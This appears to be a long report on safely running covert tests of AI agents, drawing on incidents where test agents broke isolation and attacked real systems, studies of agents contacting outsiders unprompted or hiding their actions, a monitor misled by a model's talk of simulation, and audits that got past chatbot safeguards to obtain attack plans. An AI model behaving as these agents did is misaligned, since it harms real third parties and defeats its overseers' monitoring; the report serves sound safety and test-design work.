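In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They made repairs and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion a day later. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have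 paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs and reports three incidents, one of them the malicious package that 15 outside systems downloaded. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for an invented company, found a real one with almost the same name, downloaded its user data and deleted an account. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed nothing. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch of records that its search had missed.

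OpenAI's models had a very similar accident at Irregular when they broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run tests with internet access. A similarly unclear agreement had got the Iowa courthouse testers into trouble.

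| | UK AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached outsiders | Testers opened the internet on purpose | Agents broke through the isolation | A configuration error left the internet open |
| Who noticed first | UK AISI's general security monitoring | Hugging Face | Anthropic, searching old records |
| Delay before the tester noticed | Up to 3 days | 9 days after agents first obtained working Hugging Face credentials | Up to 7 months |

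Agents overstepped in about one in 12 of UK AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first review found intrusions in six runs, or about one in 23,500. The figures aren't directly comparable because UK AISI included failed attempts and Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the rate depends heavily on the test's design. UK AISI had combined open internet access with some tasks that looked impossible.

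Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were wrongly treating these incidents as one kind of failure. He said they had one thing in common: "You just don't test without monitoring."

### What carries over to an agent at work

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists three conditions that the incidents shared: some safeguards were off, nobody monitored the runs in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Testers running a covert live test have to accept the internet access, because a deployed agent needs its connections to do its job. They can avoid the other two conditions by leaving the safeguards on and having a control team watch in real time.

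Leaving the normal setup in place seems to help a lot. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Anthropic replayed its first three incidents through the filters that guard its public models against hacking, and found that the filters would have blocked all three. These results offer little reassurance to a gas company, because the filters are meant to catch cyberattacks, and an email telling the fire service about a leak looks legitimate.

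Deployed agents also do things their users did not want. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Public documents are the source for 24 of them, and METR believes that most of those 24 happened during real use. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent also tried to hide what it had done, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record. METR chose cases it found interesting and relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, so the list cannot show how often such incidents happen. It is still evidence that a control team with access to the logs could probably see what an agent had done.

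The most practical lesson for anyone who writes an inject is that an agent can mistake something real for part of the exercise. This happened in UK AISI's worst run, in Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.7 and in OpenAI's accident at Irregular. The forged leak report needs an address, a resident's name and a telephone number, and any of these might belong to a real person. The gas company should use a building whose owner has agreed to the test and a telephone number that the control team answers.

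### How readily agents raise the alarm

The hacking incidents are little help in estimating how likely the gas company's agent is to alert the wrong people. Other tests, mostly from 2025, were more directly about reporting.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the safety document released with the model, describes test scenarios in which a user was doing something seriously wrong. When testers gave the model a command line and told it to take initiative or act boldly, it frequently locked users out of systems and emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it reported falsified clinical trial data to the US drug regulator. Anthropic warned that such reports could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information, and a covert test gives the agent misleading information on purpose.

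In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) staged misconduct and tested whether agents would report it to an outside party, such as a regulator, without the user asking them to. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported substantially more often when their standing instructions included a line encouraging them to act morally. They reported less often when their assigned task was more complex, and also when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow.

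Those results suggest that an agent with a clear procedure for gas leaks and an engineer to page is less likely to write to outsiders than one with a vague order to protect the public. This is an extrapolation from misconduct to an emergency, and an agent may treat the two differently.

An agent can also report a crime to the authorities when none has occurred, even within the simulation, and nobody has planted false evidence of one. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged when its deliveries would arrive, decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee of two dollars, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

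The FBI never received that email, because the email system was part of the simulation. Claude Opus 4's message to the drug regulator did not reach anyone either. The false tip to the Philadelphia police did arrive, and so did messages that UK AISI's agent sent to real people. In each case the agent wrote a message and called a tool to send it, and whether a person received it depended on what the testers had connected to the tool. Simulated tests therefore estimate how often an agent tries to alert outsiders, which an operator needs to know before connecting the agent to a real outbox. Providers have since replaced the models in these 2025 tests, and model families differ so widely that the gas company would have to test its own agent.

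Agents seem less ready to report one another, at least while working on a shared problem. Some of those on OpenAI's message board called the attack unethical and left, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data, but OpenAI's account mentions none that alerted its staff. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised it was out of scope.

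An agent may also lack a working way to report a problem. In the January incident that Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so was faulty, and the model eventually broke into a stranger's machine. Anthropic then ran an experiment with the internal research model from another incident, in which the target had also become unreachable. It rewrote the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, and replayed the run from the point where the target disappeared. The model gave up within four turns every time. An operator can give its agent this option permanently, so that the option doesn't reveal that a test is under way.

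### Whether the agents took the scene for fiction

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models in its incidents had attacked real systems because they were misled into believing the systems were part of a simulation. That would make the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

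Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, repeatedly wrote during the run that its surroundings were simulated. In later experiments, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs after only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It avoided that route only when told outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

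A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Relying on instructions to keep a covert test safe is therefore risky, because a rule the agent read hours earlier may have little effect on what it does.

Claude Opus 4.7 stated in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, more proof that the company was real did not change how often the model touched its systems. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut that rate from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

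These experiments have weaknesses. A replay starts with the agent's earlier misbehaviour already in its context, which may encourage further misbehaviour. Other models graded most of the answers. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for hidden doubts and found only weak signs of them.

UK AISI said in August that it had a "mixed picture" of whether its agents thought the scene was fictional, but by October it was more critical. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated people. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in models from other providers. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important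 evidence against a model even when the model has written that nothing is real.

That seems right, though it does not settle what an agent believes. An agent may sincerely believe that a scene is fictional, believe it because doing so lets it finish the task, or merely write it down. The effect on the people who receive its actions is much the same in all three cases. A model that treats a scene as fiction has less reason to hold back, and real tools carry out its actions regardless.

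Anthropic's own recreation of the test supports this. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model had said that something about the scene was fake. The newer models reached that conclusion less often, and they acted on it less often when they did. The models were right that the recreation was a simulation, so the rates may not hold in a real environment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they knew they were being tested.

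Written claims that a scene is fictional can mislead a monitor too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. A control team should therefore judge a live test by the agent's actions and treat its commentary with suspicion.

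An agent that suspects a test may behave more carefully if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, or less carefully if it thinks nobody can get hurt. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut less often after reading that the task measured its behaviour. Mythos 5 behaved recklessly while describing its surroundings as simulated. A clumsy inject could prompt either reaction.

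If the gas company's agent decides that the resident is invented, it may file the email without acting on it, which spoils the test but harms nobody. It may also decide that the fire service's address is fake too and write to it. Requiring the duty engineer to confirm a message to the fire service would reliably stop it only if the email system, rather than the agent, enforces the rule.

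## Undercover audits of AI services, and whom they might alert

Anyone can test an AI service undercover by opening an ordinary account and posing as a customer. The tester needs no help from the provider and gets the same product and safeguards as the public. Two audits in 2025 and 2026 used this method to see whether chatbots would help someone plan a violent attack.

Both audits tested providers' safeguards on chatbots without tools, which can't email the fire service. But an undercover auditor's messages look like preparations for a crime, and the provider's staff may believe them and call the police. The gas company would run the same risk if it tested its provider's safeguards with a fake threat against the pipeline.

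### Four platforms, one attempt each

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigated NORAD's false alarms when it had an earlier name, normally audits government departments, but in spring 2026 its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four provided feasible information for planning and carrying out an attack.

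According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the investigators consulted experts and settled on two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. They chose the four most used platforms and randomly assigned two to each scenario.

All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Every plan named specific targets, and three suggested when to strike. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise take.

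An attack plan from an AI model is dangerous only if it would work, so the investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews. One of the experts they consulted commanded a bomb squad at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). If the surveillance included watching the suggested targets, it created another way for the test to set off a real emergency response, because a guard who sees a stranger studying a substation has good reason to call the police.

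Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them each time. One company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. By its count, about a third of the replies were harmless answers, another third were refusals, and others steered the user towards something less harmful. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes the response of GAO's Kevin Walsh: "That’s almost showing off their safeguards, right?" His point was that the investigators still got what they wanted. The company's figures also matter for detection, because a monitoring system should easily notice a user who has received about a hundred refusals about bombs or substations.

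The audit is strong evidence that a determined user could defeat the safeguards in place at the time, but much weaker evidence of how often one would succeed, because the investigators tried each platform only once. Pooling the four attempts gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 100% for the success rate, and the interval for any single platform is far wider. The results also cannot rank the platforms, because two faced one scenario and two faced the other. In its reply to GAO, Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models.

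All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because they cannot repeat the test on newer models. To prevent misuse, GAO withheld its prompts and the details of the plans, and did not disclose which platform had produced which plan. That was probably the right choice with material this dangerous. GAO did share findings with the companies that asked for them.

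FedScoop reports that the investigators did not tell the developers about the test beforehand. They could hardly have done so, since they were testing the developers' safeguards. That reason did not apply to the police, who were not being tested. GAO's summary of its findings does not mention a warning to the police or a referral by any of the companies. The omission is weak evidence that no company made a referral, because a company that reports a suspected bomber to the police has no reason to tell the suspect, in this case the investigators.

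### Invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, ran a broader test with CNN a few months earlier. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 10 chatbots in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They used the default free versions between 5 November and 11 December 2025, as SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports.

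Eight of the 10 chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also tried to talk the user out of violence in 76% of responses.

At first sight the Claude result conflicts with GAO's, because GAO obtained a plan from Claude too. But the two audits measured different things.

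| | GAO | CCDH and CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Spring 2026 | November to December 2025 |
| Pretended user | Would-be attacker | 13-year-old boys |
| Platforms | 4 | 10 |
| Amount of testing | One attempt per platform, with many prompts | Hundreds of tests |
| Main question | Can a determined user defeat the safeguards? | How often does a young user get help? |

A chatbot can refuse most requests from a casual user and still comply when a user persists. An operator that wants to know how its agent handles emails from strangers would learn more from many ordinary attempts, as in CCDH's test, than from a single determined attack.

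OpenAI objected to CCDH's method, and several companies said they had since improved or replaced their models. The second reply is fair, but it applies to every audit of a product that changes every few months. The method is easier to criticise where the "help" was something anyone could look up, such as the campus maps of a high school that ChatGPT provided. But the user had already shown an interest in school violence, and a school secretary who knew that would not hand over a map.

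The personas supposedly lived in the United States and Ireland, according to GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. A provider that took one of these boys seriously might have alerted the police in either country. An auditor who wants to warn responders in advance therefore has to consider both the persona's supposed location and the auditor's own.

### Why a provider might call the police

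Providers have become more willing to report threatening conversations since a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence. The Next Web (2026) reports that some of them recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account, but the attacker opened another, which the company discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

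O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. It had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user does not have to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI contacts the police. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct point of contact with the Canadian police.

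GAO ran its audit after that letter. Two of the four conversations produced a target, a means and an exact time, which is more than OpenAI now requires. GAO has not disclosed whether either involved ChatGPT, but their content alone would have given a reviewer grounds to consider a referral.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore calculate how often it reports harmless people, or how many of those people are testers.

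The company also has reason to err toward reporting too much. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that in September British Columbia sued the company over the shooting. Ignoring a real attacker could lead to deaths and a government lawsuit, which are far worse for a provider than an angry complaint from an auditor visited by the police.

Other providers can make such reports too. US law permits, but does not require, a communications provider to give the authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. Each company therefore sets its own threshold. Google's general policy on user data, for example, allows the company to disclose data to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm. An audit of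 four platforms has to account for four sets of rules, each of which may have changed since the last audit.

### From a false persona to a police visit

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can end in a referral. The description makes no mention of outside testers. Applied to an auditor with an invented name, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. An automated system flags the conversation. The auditor has written the messages to resemble a real attacker's, so a flag means that the system works.
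2. A trained reviewer reads the conversation in context, along with the user's behaviour over time. An auditor who keeps asking after many refusals looks determined, and the account contains nothing to suggest research.
3. OpenAI bans the account, looks for the same user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. An auditor who opens a second account to finish the test is now doing what the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.
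4. Investigators assess the risk in more depth against structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.
5. The police try to find the user. The persona is false, but the phone number, payment card or internet connection behind it probably belongs to a real person.

The last step is an inference, because OpenAI describes its own process but not what the police do with a referral. The real person could be the auditor, a colleague who lent a credit card, or a stranger who shares the persona's name and town. A similar coincidence of names led Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a real company. Officers who expect to meet someone building a bomb will be tense when they arrive.

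Finishing the test does not stop this process. GAO's investigators had their plans within 12 hours, and a human reviewer might open such a conversation only after the auditor has logged off. The reviewer may then suspect that a user who obtained a detailed plan and stopped writing has begun to carry it out.

A referral can also be passed on to people who don't know its context. Rijo recounts a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Nothing suggests that he was testing the system, but if a record of an audit included only the user's side, it would contain only the messages the auditor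 had made up.

Such referrals are rare compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, but an auditor is more likely than an ordinary user to trigger one, because auditors deliberately write the kind of conversation that leads to referrals.

The gas company runs this risk mainly if its forged email looks like a crime. If the email threatens to blow up a pumping station, for example, the provider's reviewers will see a violent message about a real gas network in a real town. OpenAI's published process concerns ChatGPT, and a provider may handle a business customer's agent differently, perhaps by telephoning the customer first. If a switchboard operator who knew nothing of the test answered, they would confirm that the company had received a threat.

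The company can lower the risk by warning the police and giving the provider a contact who is always reachable. If the test covers the provider's safeguards, the company could tell one senior person there about it but not the reviewers.

### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

A quick explanation from an auditor may not stop an emergency response. After a false alarm at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, which did not involve a test, the armed response went ahead even though people had cancelled the alarm.

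On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student sat outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating a bag of crisps. The school's AI gun-detection system mistook the crumpled bag for a weapon and sent an alert. The school district's security staff looked at the camera images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert.

The principal had also received the alert, but did not realise that the security staff had cancelled it. She reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made the student kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon. The detector's supplier said afterwards that the system had worked as intended, since it is designed to pass possible threats to people for checking.

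The company was right in a narrow sense, because the software raised a doubtful case and human reviewers correctly rejected it. But the alarm had already gone to someone who could start a response on her own, and the reviewers' decision did not reach her in time. Human review protects people only if the system holds the alarm until reviewers decide, or if the cancellation reaches everyone who received the alarm.

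An undercover audit is vulnerable at the same point. Suppose an auditor learns of a referral and tells the provider that the attacker was invented. The provider can close its own file, but by then the FBI may have passed the information to a local police force, which may have given an address to a patrol. The FBI, the local force and the patrol must each receive the correction and believe it. Police who receive a bomb threat and then a message that it was only research have at least as much reason for doubt as the Irish police had about the forgotten explosives.

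The auditor therefore needs to know the whole chain before the test starts. For a referral from a US provider, this probably means having contacts at the provider, the FBI and the police force that covers the persona's supposed address. The gas company needs fewer contacts, because it knows which fire service and police force cover the address in its email.

### Laws that require a report

A test can also trigger a legal duty to inform the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

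Most incidents on the law's list involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, which a false scenario does not normally cause. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The legislature limited this to behaviour "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

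That exception fits a laboratory test of deception better than a covert test of a deployed agent. The gas company would design its test to learn whether the agent pages the engineer. If the agent also tried to hide its actions from the provider's monitoring, the test would have evoked behaviour it was not designed to evoke. A provider that did not know about the test could not apply the exception anyway, and might report the incident. The report would not be a false alarm in the usual sense, because the deception would be real even though the leak was invented. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the same office, so a contractor who came across an alarming work order could start an inquiry without the provider's involvement.

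In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They normally have 15 days, but only 10 after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act classes safety components used in the supply of gas as high-risk, and these might include an agent that handles leak reports. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must also tell the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

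The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health, or serious damage to property or the environment. A forged leak report that the engineer recognises as harmless does not qualify. If the agent's response to the forgery leads to a fatal accident, the accident probably qualifies, because the definition covers indirect harm and has no exception for tests.

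Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as gas supply, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

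These reporting duties pose less risk to a tester than a police referral does. Except in an emergency, providers have days to report, which usually leaves time to establish that an event was part of a test. The reports also go to officials who investigate, not to a dispatcher who sends a patrol. The risk is greatest under California's 24-hour rule, because a provider that believes lives are at stake will not wait to find out who wrote the message.

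### Who has permission to pretend

Some public authorities have explicit powers to test under a false name. Under a 2017 EU regulation, national consumer-protection authorities can buy goods and services under a cover identity when necessary to detect violations. Market-surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, can obtain samples in the same way and take them apart for evidence. The AI Act extends their powers to AI systems and lets them obtain samples remotely. A regulator could therefore open a chatbot account as an invented customer and test the service.

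These powers are designed for purchases and inspections. They give an authority a lawful reason to use a false name with a company, but they do not expressly allow it to stage an emergency. The company can still report the false customer to the police, who may not know that the regulator is running a test. GAO likewise had a request from Senator Maggie Hassan to examine malicious uses of AI. That request would help its investigators explain themselves after an arrest, but anyone reading their prompts would not have seen it.

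Independent researchers have less protection. Providers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and OpenAI's April policy lists such attempts among the uses it may prohibit. A researcher running an undercover audit may therefore lose their account before finishing the test. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise neither to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith nor to suspend their accounts. Both promises are needed because a researcher protected from lawsuits could still be locked out of the service.

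Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research carried out in a way designed to avoid harm to the public. The policy offers some reassurance to people who probe chatbots for weaknesses, but it concerns one federal law and does not bind state prosecutors. It also might not cover someone whose false threat caused a hotel to be evacuated.

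A company's promise not to sue is similarly limited because it binds only the company. The sheriff in Iowa arrested the courthouse testers despite their letter of authorisation. A researcher relying on a chatbot provider's policy would have weaker evidence of authorisation to show the police.

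## How no-notice exercises are kept from becoming incidents

A letter of authorisation helps a tester who is already talking to the police. Organisations that routinely run surprise exercises try to keep the police from coming at all, and several have written procedures for this, covering banks, government networks, nuclear sites, armies and hospital wards. These procedures were not written for AI agents, so the gas company needs to know which failure each safeguard prevents before it can judge whether the safeguard would work in its own test.

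### A small group at the top of the chain

The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out detailed rules for surprise tests of banks. Hired attackers, called the red team, spend at least 12 weeks trying to break into a bank's working systems without the knowledge of the bank's defenders, called the blue team. EU law now requires such tests of the most important banks and some other financial firms, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) makes most of the ECB's method binding.

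A control team inside the bank knows about the test, manages it and can stop it at any time. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends making this team "as small as possible", since every extra member could give the test away. It also recommends appointing a deputy for the team's leader and usually including a senior executive who can make hard decisions without having to tell anyone else about the test.

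The control team's place in the reporting chain matters as much as its size. Defenders who find an intruder report it to their superiors, and someone higher up decides whether to bring in outsiders. The ECB therefore wants trusted members of the control team at the top of that chain, so that someone who knows about the test hears of an alarm before anyone outside the bank does.

This works only for alarms that staff report to their superiors. The ECB's examples of an escalation out of control include defenders shutting down critical servers to stop the attack, which a technician may not need permission to do. The control team therefore also needs a way to learn what the defenders are doing as they do it. The European Commission lists damage by the defenders as a separate risk from damage by the attackers. At the gas company, an engineer who shut off the supply to a block of flats would do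 the same kind of damage, for equally good reasons.

The ECB wants the control team to step in only when an escalation would harm the business or involve outsiders who should not be involved, for example through a police report. If the team stopped every alarm, it would learn little about how the bank responds. When it does step in, it pauses the test, deals with the problem and reveals as little as it can.

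Sometimes a defender realizes that an attack is a test. The control team then proposes a way to continue in secret, which the financial authority's test manager must approve. For example, the team could tell the defender about the test and ask them to keep quiet. If data or important services are at risk, the control team's leader may suspend the test. As a last resort, attackers and defenders finish it together in the open. Similarly, if the duty engineer guessed that the leak was false, the gas company could tell the engineer about the test, ask them to keep quiet, and still see what the agent does.

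### People inside who can be told

Testers also need contacts wherever the control team has no member. The US Department of Energy's *Protective Force Assessment Guide* (2016) defines a trusted agent as a technically knowledgeable person from the tested site who helps plan and run the test as a neutral party. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the same term for its contacts in the government bodies it tests.

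CISA (2024) describes one of its no-notice assessments, which it calls SILENTSHIELD, of a large federal organisation in 2023. The red team got in through a web server with a known flaw and promptly told the trusted agents about the flaw. This exposed one of the team's own routes, but keeping quiet would have left the organisation vulnerable to real attackers. The organisation still took more than two weeks to install the available fix, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw. If the gas company's testers discover that the agent is ignoring genuine leak reports, they too must report it at once rather than wait for the debriefing.

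Trusted agents also help with deconfliction, which means asking the testers whether a suspicious event is theirs. A wrong answer may lead defenders to fight a test as if it were an attack or dismiss an attack as a test. CISA told the organisation's security centre about the assessment after five months. Over the next three months, they reviewed events together and separated the red team's traces from signs of a possible real intruder. The testers could do this only because they knew exactly what they had done. The gas company's control team likewise needs a register of every false message, with its time and wording, so that it can answer "not ours" within seconds when a real leak report arrives.

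CISA's red team also moved from the tested organisation's network into that of another federal body that trusted the organisation. Federal law allows CISA to test federal systems for weaknesses with or without advance notice. A gas company has no such power over its contractors. The sheriff in Iowa showed what can happen when testers rely on permission from the wrong authority.

### Guards who stay out of the exercise

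US nuclear sites stage mock attacks on their own guards. A real attacker could strike while the guards are busy and carrying harmless weapons, so the Department of Energy keeps a shadow force of guards with live ammunition who stay out of the exercise and respond only to a real emergency.

Guards in the shadow force carry loaded guns and might mistake a mock attacker for a real one, so a controller keeps them apart from the players. The department's standard on *Exercises* requires continuous, direct supervision of these guards, preferably by one of the force's own supervisors. It also requires organisers to tell the managers of the buildings involved in advance, and it lets any participant stop an activity that looks unsafe. That last rule covers dangers the controllers cannot see, but it relies on participants knowing they are in an exercise.

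The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives commercial nuclear plants advance notice of security exercises, partly so that operators can arrange one set of security officers for the exercise and another to guard the plant. This makes the exercises somewhat less realistic, which the NRC accepts to keep the plant guarded throughout.

Hospitals face the same problem when they rehearse emergencies on working wards. *Design of simulation-based medical education* concludes that unannounced simulations need extra staff to replace those taking part. For the gas company, this means having a second engineer and a second crew on duty for real leaks throughout the test. This extra staffing is probably the most expensive part of the plan, but without it a resident with a real leak may have to wait while the duty engineer investigates a false one.

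### Neighbours who learn when the troops do

Armies also run surprise exercises to test how fast their soldiers can get ready. A foreign government that sees tanks leaving their barracks cannot easily tell such an exercise from preparations for an attack. The *Vienna Document 1999* (OSCE, 1999), an agreement on military openness among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, normally requires 42 days' notice of large exercises. When an exercise is a surprise to the troops involved, the state instead notifies the others when the troops begin.

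This timing works because the notice comes too late to spoil the surprise, but still saves other governments from having to guess what the movements mean. The later 2011 version of the agreement keeps the rule. States sometimes do more than it requires. BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document* (2025) reports that Belarus voluntarily told the other parties about a snap readiness exercise while it was under way.

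A notice of this kind shows only that the sender calls the activity an exercise. In February 2014, Russia announced a snap exercise involving about 150,000 troops while its forces were taking control of Crimea. Anyone told of a test therefore needs a reason to believe it, and a short warning leaves little time to check. The gas company can address this by agreeing on the arrangement with the fire service weeks earlier, including who will call and from which number. It can then give the exact time only when the email goes out.

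Hospitals sometimes tell staff that a test is coming but not when. In *Stroke Code From EMS to Thrombectomy*, organisers emailed all potential participants this kind of notice about stroke simulations at the start of each month. The gas company could tell its engineers once a year that it tests its leak response without warning. They would be a little more alert all year but still wouldn't know which report is false.

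### Reasons to call it off

A hospital ward can become too busy for a simulation within minutes, so many hospitals agree beforehand on "no-go" criteria, the conditions that rule one out. *National Emergency Department Overcrowding Scale as a Predictor* (Croft, Gerhart and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria used by a large emergency department in St. Louis. The absolute reasons to cancel were severe overcrowding, an inspection by the hospital's accreditor, a simultaneous mass-casualty drill, a severe weather alert, and a serious injury to a first responder on duty. Shortages of doctors or nurses were relative reasons, which left room for judgement.

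Writing the list in advance helps because organisers who have spent weeks preparing will be tempted to decide on the day that the ward is not too busy to go ahead. *Building an Adaptable Pediatric Intensive Care Unit Simulation Portfolio* describes a children's intensive care unit where staff used a decision tree to choose a type of simulation the ward could handle, so the alternative to a full exercise was often a smaller one rather than cancellation.

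Unannounced simulations are often cancelled. The St. Louis department called off 6 of 16 planned sessions (37.5%), and *Design of simulation-based medical education* cites cancellation rates of 28% to 67%. At those rates, a company would have to schedule about 14 to 30 tests to complete ten. A testing programme that never cancels probably has cancellation criteria that are too weak, or organisers who ignore them.

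Calling-off criteria do not help once an exercise has started, so some organisations put a specific person in charge of safety. *Developing a simulation safety policy for translational simulation programs in healthcare* (Brazil, Scott and colleagues, 2022) describes near misses at an Australian health service. Clinicians absorbed in a scenario set off the real emergency call system, and security officers unaware of another simulation forcefully restrained an actor playing a disturbed patient. The service now appoints a safety officer for each simulation on a working ward. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose exercise doctrine many American states and cities follow, likewise makes a specific controller responsible for safety, so that it is not a side task for someone busy running the scenario.

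### "This is an exercise" and "this is real"

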